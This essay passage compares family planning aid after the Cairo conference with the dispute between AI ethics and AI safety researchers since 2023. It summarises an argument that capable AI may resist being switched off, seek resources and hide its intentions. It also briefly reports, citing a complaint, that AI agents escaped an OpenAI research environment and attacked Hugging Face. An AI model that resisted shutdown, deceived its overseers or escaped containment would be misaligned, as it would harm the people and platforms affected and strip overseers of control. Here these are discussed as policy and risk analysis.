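The sharpest drop in the series is also hard to attribute to the goals. Recorded American spending fell from $183 million in 2003 to $34 million in 2004, then recovered to $253 million in 2005. Grollman and colleagues consider the fall consistent with the Mexico City policy, but irregular reporting is a more likely cause. The policy was still in force when spending recovered, and it restricts who may receive money rather than how much Congress appropriates.

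Feminist organisations claim that the list had a larger effect. *Breaking through the development silos* (Troncoso, Khanna and colleagues, 2012), written for DAWN, the network of Southern feminists that had helped to shape the Cairo programme, calls the goals a "huge challenge" to carrying it out. Gillespie, in *Whatever Happened to Family Planning And, for That Matter, Reproductive Health*, treats the exclusion as a sign of a priority that was already declining. The budgets fit his reading better, because funding for family planning had stopped growing before anyone drafted the goals, though the omission probably made recovery harder.

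### The target added in 2007

In January 2005 the UN's advisory Millennium Project, led by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, argued that the goals were out of reach without sexual and reproductive health services. That September, leaders at the UN World Summit endorsed universal access to reproductive health. *The Millennium Development Goals And Reproductive Health* (Crossette 2005) reports that Canada proposed adding the word "rights", but only the Netherlands, Panama and Sweden gave the proposal much support. *Population policies, programmes and the environment* records that the General Assembly approved the new target in 2006. The UN introduced indicators for the target in 2007, so histories differ on when it was added.

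The Bush administration opposed the addition, as did C-Fam, a Catholic advocacy group in New York. C-Fam's *Drumbeat Continues to Include Abortion in Millennium Development Goals* warned that "in some UN circles" reproductive health care includes abortion, and a white paper from its International Organizations Research Group called the target a "phantom goal". Many of the target's supporters did want safe abortion to be available. But the four indicators measured contraceptive use, births to adolescents, antenatal care and unmet need for family planning, so no government could improve its score by changing its abortion law.

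Funding for family planning then grew from $452 million in 2008 to $886 million in 2013, by Grollman and colleagues' count. The change of government when President Obama took office accounts for much of the growth. American funding, including the contribution to UNFPA, rose from $471 million in 2008 to $715 million in 2010, according to KFF's *U.S. Funding for International Family Planning & Reproductive Health*.

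### The London Summit

In July 2012 the British government and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation held a summit on family planning in London, where donors and others pledged $2.6 billion. The foundation promised an extra $560 million by 2020, which brought its total to $1 billion, and Britain promised $800 million over eight years. The organisers wanted 120 million more women in the poorest countries to be using contraception by 2020, but the actual increase was about half that.

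The sponsors presented contraception as a matter of women's health, rights and choice, and said little about population growth. Researchers estimated that access to family planning could prevent up to a third of maternal deaths. The Gates Foundation kept abortion out of its women's health work, which made the cause safer for politicians but left out part of what the feminists at Cairo had wanted. Some critics still suspected that the motive was population control, because so much of the money was for buying contraceptives for African women.

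How donors distributed the money gives some support to the official account. Aid increasingly went to countries with high unmet need, the measure governments had adopted at Cairo in place of demographic quotas. Grollman and colleagues ranked countries by the share of women with unmet need. The highest-ranked countries, which together accounted for a fifth of all unmet need, received about 18% of family planning aid in 2003 and 37% in 2013. This doesn't rule out a demographic motive, since countries with high unmet need often have high birth rates. The sums were also small. In 2013, 24 of the 53 countries where unmet need exceeded 20% received less than a dollar per woman of reproductive age.

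KFF, an American health policy research group, has tracked donor governments' funding for family planning since the summit. Direct aid reached $1.4 billion in 2014, 32% more than in 2012. Total funding peaked at $1.58 billion in 2019 and fell to $1.36 billion by 2024, according to *Donor Government Funding for Family Planning in 2024* (Wexler, Kates and Lief, 2025).

| Donor government | 2014, direct aid | 2024, including a share of UNFPA contributions |
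|---|---|---|
| United States | $637 million | $580 million |
| Britain | $328 million | $190 million |
| Netherlands | $164 million | $195 million |
| Sweden | $70 million | $116 million |
| All donors | $1.4 billion | $1.36 billion |

Direct aid was worth roughly 30% less in 2024 than in 2014, after adjusting for a rise of about a third in American prices. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because KFF and some of the donors changed their methods in between. Britain, which had co-hosted the summit, had the largest fall in the table. The year 2024 was the first since KFF began counting in which no donor government increased its funding.

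### The American withdrawal

In 2025 the new Trump administration froze and then cancelled most American family planning projects abroad. With Congress's approval, it also rescinded that year's funding, which Congress had already voted. It proposed no family planning budget for 2026.

The United States had supplied 43% of donor governments' funding. Wexler and colleagues wrote that the other governments would need to nearly double their contributions to fill the gap. Their figures imply an increase of about 74%, but even that was very unlikely because the Netherlands, Britain and Canada had all signalled aid cuts.

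Congress did not accept the proposal to end the programme. It appropriated $607.5 million for family planning and reproductive health, according to Hicks (2026) in *Congress Funded Women's Health. Trump's Team Found a Detour*, a newsletter hostile to the administration. The sum is the same as in 2016, but after ten years of inflation it would buy perhaps a quarter less. It may buy almost nothing, because Hicks reports that the administration is withholding nearly $605 million or plans to redirect it. *Trump Administration Signals Intent to Bypass Congress, Siphon Funding Away* (2026), by the advocacy group Public Citizen, also describes a budget document that indicates the administration intends to withhold the money.

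A named budget line protects American family planning aid only if presidents spend the money Congress approves. The Center for Global Development's *If the New Congress Restores US Aid Levels, It Must Support* (2026) points out that Democratic control of both chambers from January 2027 gives Congress more room for larger aid budgets. They will not help family planning much unless Congress can also make the administration spend them.

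### Births and women in the lean years

Around 2000, fertility stopped falling in several African countries. In Kenya, the best-known case, national surveys showed fertility falling from about eight births per woman in the late 1970s to 4.7 in 1998, then rising to 4.9 in 2003. The demographer John Bongaarts found in 2008 that the decline had stalled in more than half of the sub-Saharan countries where it had begun. Some of the stalls may not be real, because women and interviewers often misdate births, but few demographers dismiss all of them.

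People who regret the Cairo programme tend to point to weaker family planning programmes. Contraceptive use did grow slowly. Yamin and Boulanger cite a study of the 26 countries where fewer than 10% of women used contraception in 1990. In 16 of them, all African, use had risen by less than ten percentage points twenty years later.

The timing only partly fits this explanation. Kenya's 2003 survey counted births from roughly the previous three years, so women had conceived most of those children before the drops in family planning funding that UNFPA recorded for 2003 and Grollman and colleagues recorded for 2004. But the flat budgets of the late 1990s and the shift of staff into AIDS work came early enough to affect these births.

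The rival explanation is that girls' schooling was disrupted in the 1980s. In *Stalls in Africa's fertility decline partly result from disruptions in female education*, Kebede, Goujon and Lutz (2019) combined surveys of about 670,000 women in 18 African countries. They found that girls' schooling had stopped improving in some of these countries during years of economic and political turmoil. The girls who missed out reached their main childbearing years around 2000, and women with less schooling have more children on average. The researchers estimate that without the interruption, there would have been about 13 million fewer births between 1995 and 2010.

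Schooling explains the timing better than aid does, though both could have contributed. Women with little education and money are more likely to depend on public clinics, so a weak programme would affect them most. Aid records are too rough to separate the effects. For example, Grollman and colleagues find almost no family planning aid to Malawi in 2007, but KFF lists $5.6 million from the United States alone.

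The harm to women is easier to establish than the effect on birth rates. In middle and western Africa, the share of women with an unmet need for contraception was nearly the same in 2010 as in 1990. Because populations there had grown quickly, many more women wanted to avoid pregnancy but were not using contraception. More aid would have reached some of them, whatever its effect on national fertility.

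### Low fertility and the verdicts on Cairo

While funding recovered and fell again, many governments began to worry about low birth rates. *Can the International Conference on Population and Development Programme of Action* (Brown and Hardee, 2024) reports that two thirds of countries now have fertility below the level needed to replace each generation, and nearly a fifth average fewer than 1.4 births per woman. Of the 197 governments it covers between 2015 and 2019, 69 had policies to lower fertility and 55 had policies to raise it.

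Low birth rates in countries such as Italy and South Korea make general alarm about world population much harder to sustain. They are not an argument against contraception in the countries, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa, where women still have four or more children. There is little sign that low birth rates caused the recent cuts, since the European donors and Canada were reducing aid as a whole.

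Brown and Hardee defend the Cairo programme against both its admirers and its critics. They point out that governments had kept slower population growth among its aims, and that later advocates treated "population" as a suspect word. They also cite a review of 15 national and regional population policies written in Africa and Asia after Cairo, all of which aimed to lower fertility. So concern about population growth survived in the countries where growth was fastest, even as it became awkward to mention at international meetings.

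They are right about the text, but it did little to protect the concern, because most people remembered the conference for abandoning that concern. The demographer John May, whom they quote, says that Cairo delegitimised discussion of population. Yamin and Boulanger defend the conference on different grounds, arguing that it set the right aims and that the damage came afterwards, when officials reduced a broad programme of women's rights to a single count of maternal deaths.

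Sinding had come to think that reproductive health was too diffuse a cause to hold politicians' interest, but funding after 2012 is evidence against the strongest version of his argument. In the years just after Cairo, family planning aid was highest in 1995, at about $1.2 billion in 2019 prices. In 2019 donor governments gave $1.58 billion, nearly a third more, after seven years in which the sponsors had talked about health and choice and hardly mentioned population growth. But the sponsors had also narrowed the subject back to contraception, which is close to the focus Sinding thought Cairo had lost.

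## The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety since 2023

Feminists and population experts spent years negotiating the text they both defended at Cairo, but AI ethics and AI safety researchers have never negotiated anything comparable. Their disagreement was mostly confined to academia until the spring of 2023, when two open letters brought the possibility of human extinction to the attention of heads of government, and ethics researchers publicly objected.

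### Two open letters

The first was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published it in late March, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. They also wanted new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 31,000 people eventually signed.

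The second letter, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, came out on 30 May. It ranked "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice such concerns, and that they wanted to publicise how many experts shared them. Goudarzi (2023), writing for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement was easier for executives to sign than the pause letter because it proposed no policy, whereas the pause letter had asked companies to stop doing something.

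Earlier that year the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea that AI could cause human extinction. Officials soon took it more seriously. *Big bang, low bar*, a philosophical article on how to assess such risks, notes that the question reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held a summit on AI safety that November. The letters were probably not the only cause, since ChatGPT had made AI an everyday topic a few months earlier.

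### The charge of distraction

The pause letter's first reference was to "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Within days, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter ignored harms already under way: the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", synthetic media that reproduce prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that it was dangerous to be distracted by a fantasy of utopia or apocalypse.

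They overstated the point a little, because the signatories had raised propaganda and job losses and had asked for watermarks. But most of the publicity went to the pause and the dangers of more powerful systems. In June an editorial in the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords later called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, though its committee would not rule out a catastrophe.

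The argument has force even if the future danger is real. If an algorithm wrongly refuses someone a loan this year, research on superintelligence does nothing to help them. Roytburg and Miller describe the worry as "deferred justice", in which fairness has to wait until someone has dealt with a speculative risk.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that talk of extinction distracts from present harms only if three conditions hold. There must be some effect, such as a shift in legislation, the talk must have caused it, and it must draw effort away from those harms. They find little evidence for any of the three. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some trade-offs exist. Effort spent removing bias from training data, for example,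 might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is partly a defence by the people under criticism.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024), a Swedish mathematician whose sympathies are mainly with safety, treats it as an empirical question whether attention to one field reduces attention to the other. He points out that attention to one can increase the total for both. Suppose ministers spend 100 hours a year on AI risks, 80 of them on ethics and 20 on safety. If safety rises to 50 hours and the total stays fixed, ethics drops to 50. If the alarm raises the total to 150 hours, safety still gets 50 and ethics rises to 100.

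Häggström cites two early studies but considers neither conclusive. Erich Grunewald looked at measures of attention and resources during 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained substantially after the letters. However, his figures cannot separate the effect of the letters from that of the general excitement about ChatGPT, which would have raised interest in every kind of AI risk. Daniel Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety became more supportive of work on ethical problems.

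### The survey experiments

The best direct test is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited participants through Prolific, a paid survey platform, and balanced the samples by gender and ideology.

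Participants in three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI as a threat to human existence, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

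The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction hypothesis were right, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table gives the change in those ratings, with P-values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. A low P-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

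| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from chance. The seventh, the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second study, fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger third study did not reproduce this fall, but it had no British participants, so it cannot rule out a small effect in Britain. Across all groups in the third study, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to cause them, but they rated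 the impact of the two about equally.

This is good evidence against the idea that a reader who worries about extinction stops worrying about bias. But it comes from a single exposure to five headlines, and months of news coverage might have a different effect. The ratings also didn't make participants choose between the dangers, because someone can give both nine out of ten. In some of the studies, the researchers also asked people to rank risks, which is closer to a real choice, but their conclusion about distraction is based on the ratings.

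If a parliamentary committee has ten days for hearings on AI and spends four of them on loss of control, it has six left for everything else, however worried its members are about both. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussing distant problems does not automatically make people less alert to today's. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, likewise concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

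Family planning lost relatively little of its existing money to AIDS, but it missed most of the growth in health aid. If extinction risk harms AI ethics in a similar way, AI ethics budgets will still grow, but more slowly than they otherwise would have, which is difficult to see in a survey or even in a set of accounts.

### Whose interests the warnings serve

The suspicion about companies arises because a warning about a product's power is also a kind of advertisement. An executive who announces that AI might overpower humanity is also telling investors that it can do extraordinary things. Such warnings also direct regulators' attention to systems that do not exist yet and away from those on sale. Gebru and colleagues objected to the pause letter's phrase "powerful digital minds" partly for this reason, arguing that it blames the software for what its builders do. One of them, Margaret Mitchell,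 told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*) that the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the institute, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation.

Swoboda and colleagues answer that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the timing, because it could account for both the fear of AI and the investment in it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. They add that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that a company that frightens the public invites regulation.

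The tobacco comparison is less helpful than it looks, because an AI company can perhaps raise money by calling its product too powerful, which no cigarette company could have done. Häggström grants that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic pay "at least lip service" to safety while racing ahead. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a commercial motive in executives who signed a statement that committed them to nothing, although a warning that profits a company can still be true. The suspicion is much weaker against people who asked for a halt to training, or against Hinton, who left Google mainly so that he could criticise the company freely.

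### How strong the evidence is

Ethics researchers can point to people whom AI systems have already harmed, while human extinction has no precedent. Meredith Whittaker, an AI ethicist whom Häggström quotes, called the danger "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute called it "very unlikely and speculative". Hoes and Gilardi mention a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction at 5%, but surveys of experts measure opinion and do not settle the question.

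Häggström replies that people can build machines far better than humans at the skills needed to take control, and may do so fairly soon. Evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, and he sees no reason to think that it reached the maximum. He also argues that intelligence does not guarantee humane goals, and that almost any goal gives a system reasons to avoid being switched off, to acquire resources and to hide its intentions until it is strong enough to act on them. He admits that this second part of his argument is "not literally proven".

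AI has improved so much since 2023 that doubts about the first part now carry less weight. The second part is harder to judge, because it predicts the behaviour of systems more capable than any that researchers can study. But AI could contribute to a catastrophe even if the second part is wrong. Swoboda and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which researchers took an AI system built to design medicines and used it to generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. In that case the danger comes from a human user, which is a more familiar kind of risk.

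This leads to a milder objection that matters more for budgets. If catastrophe would come from human recklessness or malice, governments could prevent it through the ordinary work of making companies careful, and would hardly need a separate programme on superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They agree that such work would reduce many serious risks, but reply that officials can't tell which kinds of carelessness are dangerous without studying the extreme cases. They are right, and the Cairo budget gives a further reason for caution about relying on a broader programme. Governments there expected family planning to remain the largest item within a broader health programme, but donors spent the money on other things.

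### Who speaks for humanity

The fourth objection is about who decides which risks matter. Gebru and colleagues wanted a say for immigrants under automated border surveillance, gig workers, artists whose work companies had used without permission, and workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering AI output. Few such people belong to the AI safety community. Campos and Schiff report the criticism that the community is a "near-monoculture" and note that only a minority of members of its two founding institutes had a background in technical AI research.

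In 2024, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the community to a family of futurist movements, which they linked to eugenics. One of these movements, longtermism, gives great moral weight to the vast number of people who might live in the distant future. Torres thinks even safety advocates who now want to slow AI down will join the race to superintelligence once they believe they can control it.

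Häggström calls much of this "grievance archaeology" and accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting a quotation from Hinton to remove his statement that bias and discrimination need urgent action. But he says that reading Torres helped him understand a view he had thought absurd. He recalls that until about 2022, many safety researchers treated talk of slowing AI development as almost taboo. He now advises them to drop longtermist arguments in public debate, since a threat to everyone alive today is reason enough to act.

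That advice addresses the philosophy but not representation. A danger can be real whoever first describes it, but the choice of remedy depends heavily on who takes part in the decision. The same criticism applies to parts of AI ethics. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither visions of apocalypse nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI may do to poorer countries.

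Häggström's psychological explanation is less persuasive. He suggests that ethicists dismiss extinction risk partly because a danger that threatens everyone equally does not fit a politics of privileged and marginalised groups. He labels this as speculation, and one could just as easily speculate about the motives of people whose careers depend on extinction risk.

### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

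When the pause letter and the reply are compared demand by demand, the two sides look closer than their language suggests.

| Measure | Future of Life Institute letter | Gebru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Marking synthetic media | Watermarks and records of origin | Agree; they had proposed this in 2021 |
| Responsibility for harm | Legal liability | Builders accountable for what their products put out |
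| Outside scrutiny | Independent audits and certification | Compulsory disclosure of training data and model design |
| Who decides | Not "unelected tech leaders" | Agree, but want the people most affected to have a say |
| Six-month pause | Central demand | Not among their demands |
| Public money for technical safety research | Yes | Not among their demands |

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had already recommended building on this kind of overlap. They borrowed the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from legal theory, where it describes judges who agree on a ruling but not on the principle behind it. Similarly, one legislator might vote for compulsory audits because of racial bias and another because of bioweapons. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, took a similar approach in a joint letter that proposed three American policies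 to address both present harms and emerging threats.

Others have also tried to connect the two sides' reasons for concern. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that the political and social damage AI does now can make other existential risks worse. For instance, a society that cannot agree on basic facts would probably handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. This gives safety advocates a reason of their own to care about disinformation. The paper offers this argument as a first step and does not estimate how large the effect is.

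Outside the public quarrel, many experts worry about both kinds of risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 specialists which three of 24 risk areas most concerned them for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen most often (26.8%), followed by centralised power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Random picking would have given every area 12.5%, so some areas stood out, but none came close to consensus. The top five include concerns from both communities.

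### How far the two fields work together

Research papers contain less open hostility than the letters do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the great majority of papers do not engage with the other field. They classified only 32 of 3,555 as radical confrontation, meaning an attempt to discredit the other side, and 26 of those came from ethics and six from safety. This fits Häggström's impression that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from ethicists. Still, 60% of safety papers never mention ethics, and ignoring a field is another way of treating its concerns as unimportant.

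Another 59 papers do the opposite and develop a shared approach to a problem. They tend to be about whose values an AI system should follow, and none deals with making systems robust against attack, which is a large part of technical safety work. These small counts depend on a language model's classifications. The researchers scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores matched the model's only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own scores, so the final figure overstates the method's reliability.

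Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data show a real gap between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" are shuffled at random. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two groups. This is weaker evidence of a divide, because the figure was still 52.9% under random labels. Most of the concentration is therefore a normal feature of scientific networks, in which a few prolific people have many co-authors.

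They propose joint conference tracks, mixed review panels and tests that measure both fairness and resistance to misuse. These would help researchers meet but would do less about the disagreement over priorities, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect has a lot to do with who funds whom.

### The alliance test

Hodgson and Watkins applied three conditions to the Cairo alliance: shared beliefs, a common goal and mutual benefit. The same conditions are useful for judging whether the AI ethics and AI safety camps could form an alliance.

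On beliefs, the two communities agree that companies are releasing systems they do not properly understand and that the companies should not be left to regulate themselves. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, argued in 2022 that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it have the same problem, because the companies "do not know how to control their AIs". The two communities disagree about whether the worst danger exists. When Gebru and colleagues called powerful digital minds "imaginary", they were asking safety advocates to give up their central belief, much as Bella Abzug had asked the population experts to give up theirs before Cairo. Some ethicists take the danger seriously, but the loudest voices on each side do not meet this condition.

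The two camps agree more on goals, at least for now. Both want audits, disclosure and liability, and both would like companies to race less. Their aims could still diverge. A company might learn to control its systems reliably and then use them for mass surveillance, which would satisfy some safety advocates and appal most ethicists. There is already disagreement over open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Safety researchers mostly worry about misuse and lean towards restricting access, while many ethics researchers worry that restrictions would leave a few firms in control. Even a technical fix can bring the aims into conflict. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalised groups.

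Both sides could gain considerably from an alliance. Ethics researchers could give safety advocates documented cases to put before legislators, links to the people affected, and some protection against the charge of working for the industry. Safety advocates could offer access to senior officials and laboratories, and a sense of urgency that discussions of fairness often lack. But ethicists might lend credibility to what they regard as hype, and safety advocates might see the provisions on catastrophic risk bargained away while those on ethics pass. At Cairo, the feminists gained the use of an existing network of clinics and budgets. Neither AI community has anything of that size to share, which makes a takeover less likely but also gives them less reason to stay together.

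The ethics and safety communities can also find partners elsewhere. Häggström describes a triangle of ethics, safety and accelerationism, the view that excessive caution is the main threat to AI's benefits. He wants ethics and safety to unite against accelerationism, but others pair the three differently. In a public debate in June 2023, Melanie Mitchell joined the accelerationist Yann LeCun to argue against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark that AI posed no existential threat. Torres groups safety with the accelerationists. Because their beliefs differ so much and their goals overlap mainly on regulation, the ethics and safety communities are more likely to cooperate on particular bills than to form a lasting coalition.

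## Campaigns that join extinction risk to jobs and children

Before Cairo, women's health campaigners won over people with different aims by showing them that the new programme served those aims too. Since 2025, some campaigners on catastrophic AI risk have tried something similar. AI ethics researchers are few, and many reject the cause, so these campaigners have turned to parents, unions, churches and people fighting data centres near their homes. Much of the case for doing so comes from one piece of message testing.

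### Testing the messages

In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

The survey used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. Each of the 18 messages therefore appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18). The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "least" picks from its "most" picks and divide by its number of appearances, which fits the paper's account of what a zero means. A message that appears 100 times and gets 35 "most" picks and 20 "least" picks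 would score +0.15.

Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly, and existential risk came last, behind inequality and mental health.

Two of the four researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. The others work for Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They worry about extinction, so they had no reason to want it to come last. But Seismic had identified jobs and relationships as promising topics in an earlier survey, so the result also supports a strategy it favoured.

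The ranking is probably right for the messages they tested, but it doesn't show that the lowest-ranked theme puts people off, since one theme had to come last. Concern about the themes looks similar when people don't have to choose between them. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, and in Seismic's survey 57% worried about jobs and 60% about relationships.

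Each theme's score also depends on three sentences. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the mental health score, which averaged zero without it. The abstract puts existential risk last "across all demographics", but it came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. A pandemic engineered with AI would also be a catastrophe, but it belongs under weapons, the theme that came third.

The result for jobs has a different weakness. People in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may be the better theme for a campaign. The three messages about children scored about equally well, and concern for children's safety crosses party lines. Internet searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of a 16-year-old's death. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the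 same time, which they had not done after the open letters of 2023.

According to the paper, the extinction message made a weak showing because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and ignore dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. The researchers admit that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, did move the public, which they attribute to many viewers' memories of the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If that is right, loss of control should become a stronger message once people have seen an example of it.

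### What polls have found since

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of the company's research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*.

Polls that autumn found that many Americans were worried about AI. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) seems to describe the same poll as Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), which says about two thirds saw a "moderate risk", a much milder response than fear. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey of 1,000 registered voters by the communications firm Bryson Gillette. In that survey, 58%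 opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

That 61% is close to the level of concern that Trippenbach and colleagues reported before the attack. The questions differ, so the comparison could miss a real rise, but the figures show no obvious jump. They also do not overturn the ranking, because no one in these polls had to choose between extinction and jobs. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it, and they worried about jobs.

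One newer survey agrees with the 2025 test. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, cites an Anthropic survey in which job loss was the top concern, named by 64%, and rogue AI came last, named by 27%. The forced-choice test would have to be repeated to show whether the attack changed the order.

### The coalitions

The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, released a *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". They included Prince Harry and Meghan, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and the Pope's adviser on AI, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon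 and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. In its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the Center for AI Safety, which ran the one-sentence extinction statement, called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign a letter on AI safety.

The news site CyberScoop lists the fears behind the call, from unemployment to existential harm, but the demand concerned only superintelligence. A union member worried about wages and a computer scientist worried about extinction could both sign it, though it had no separate clause for either concern.

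For its next, much wider project, the institute brought unions, faith groups, conservative media figures and progressive organisations to New Orleans in January 2026. Hardin (2026) recounts in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* that they drew up a set of principles there, which the institute released in March. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) warns in its preamble of a "race to replace", in which AI displaces humans first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions.

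The Pakistani newspaper Dawn counts 34 principles in five groups. The first group is about human control of AI, and loss of control fits most naturally there. The others cover concentrated power, threats to human experience, personal freedom and the responsibility of companies. A legislator could act on those four, call the result pro-human, and do little about catastrophe. The Cairo funding target had the same flaw, because donors could meet its single total with AIDS money while family planning fell short.

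The institute also published a poll of 1,004 likely voters, *New Poll* (2026), in which more than eight in ten backed human oversight of AI. The sponsor wrote the pairs of opposing statements that respondents chose between, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

In September 2026 the coalition met in Washington for a "Pro-Human Assembly". NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) treats the pairing of Sanders, a socialist senator, with Bannon, a former Trump adviser, as a sign that AI is upsetting political alliances. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was due to join them.

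In the Cairo case, feminists wrote the new programme and the population experts joined it. In 2025 and 2026, by contrast, an organisation that fears catastrophe convened the meetings and published the texts. But its partners have far more members, and they can make their own demands in Congress.

### The argument over broadening

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, makes the political case for a broad movement in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He argues that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. In his view, AI safety cannot match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, so it needs allies. A march on Anthropic's office in March 2026 against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. McCoy thinks concerns about jobs,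 surveillance, children and data centres would draw many more.

John Sherman, who runs the non-profit GuardRail Now, is still mainly concerned about extinction but wants to "take side roads to get to the destination". The climate campaigner's essay supports this approach from experience, reporting that years of frightening climate messages produced denial and helplessness, and that people began to care when campaigners talked about daily life.

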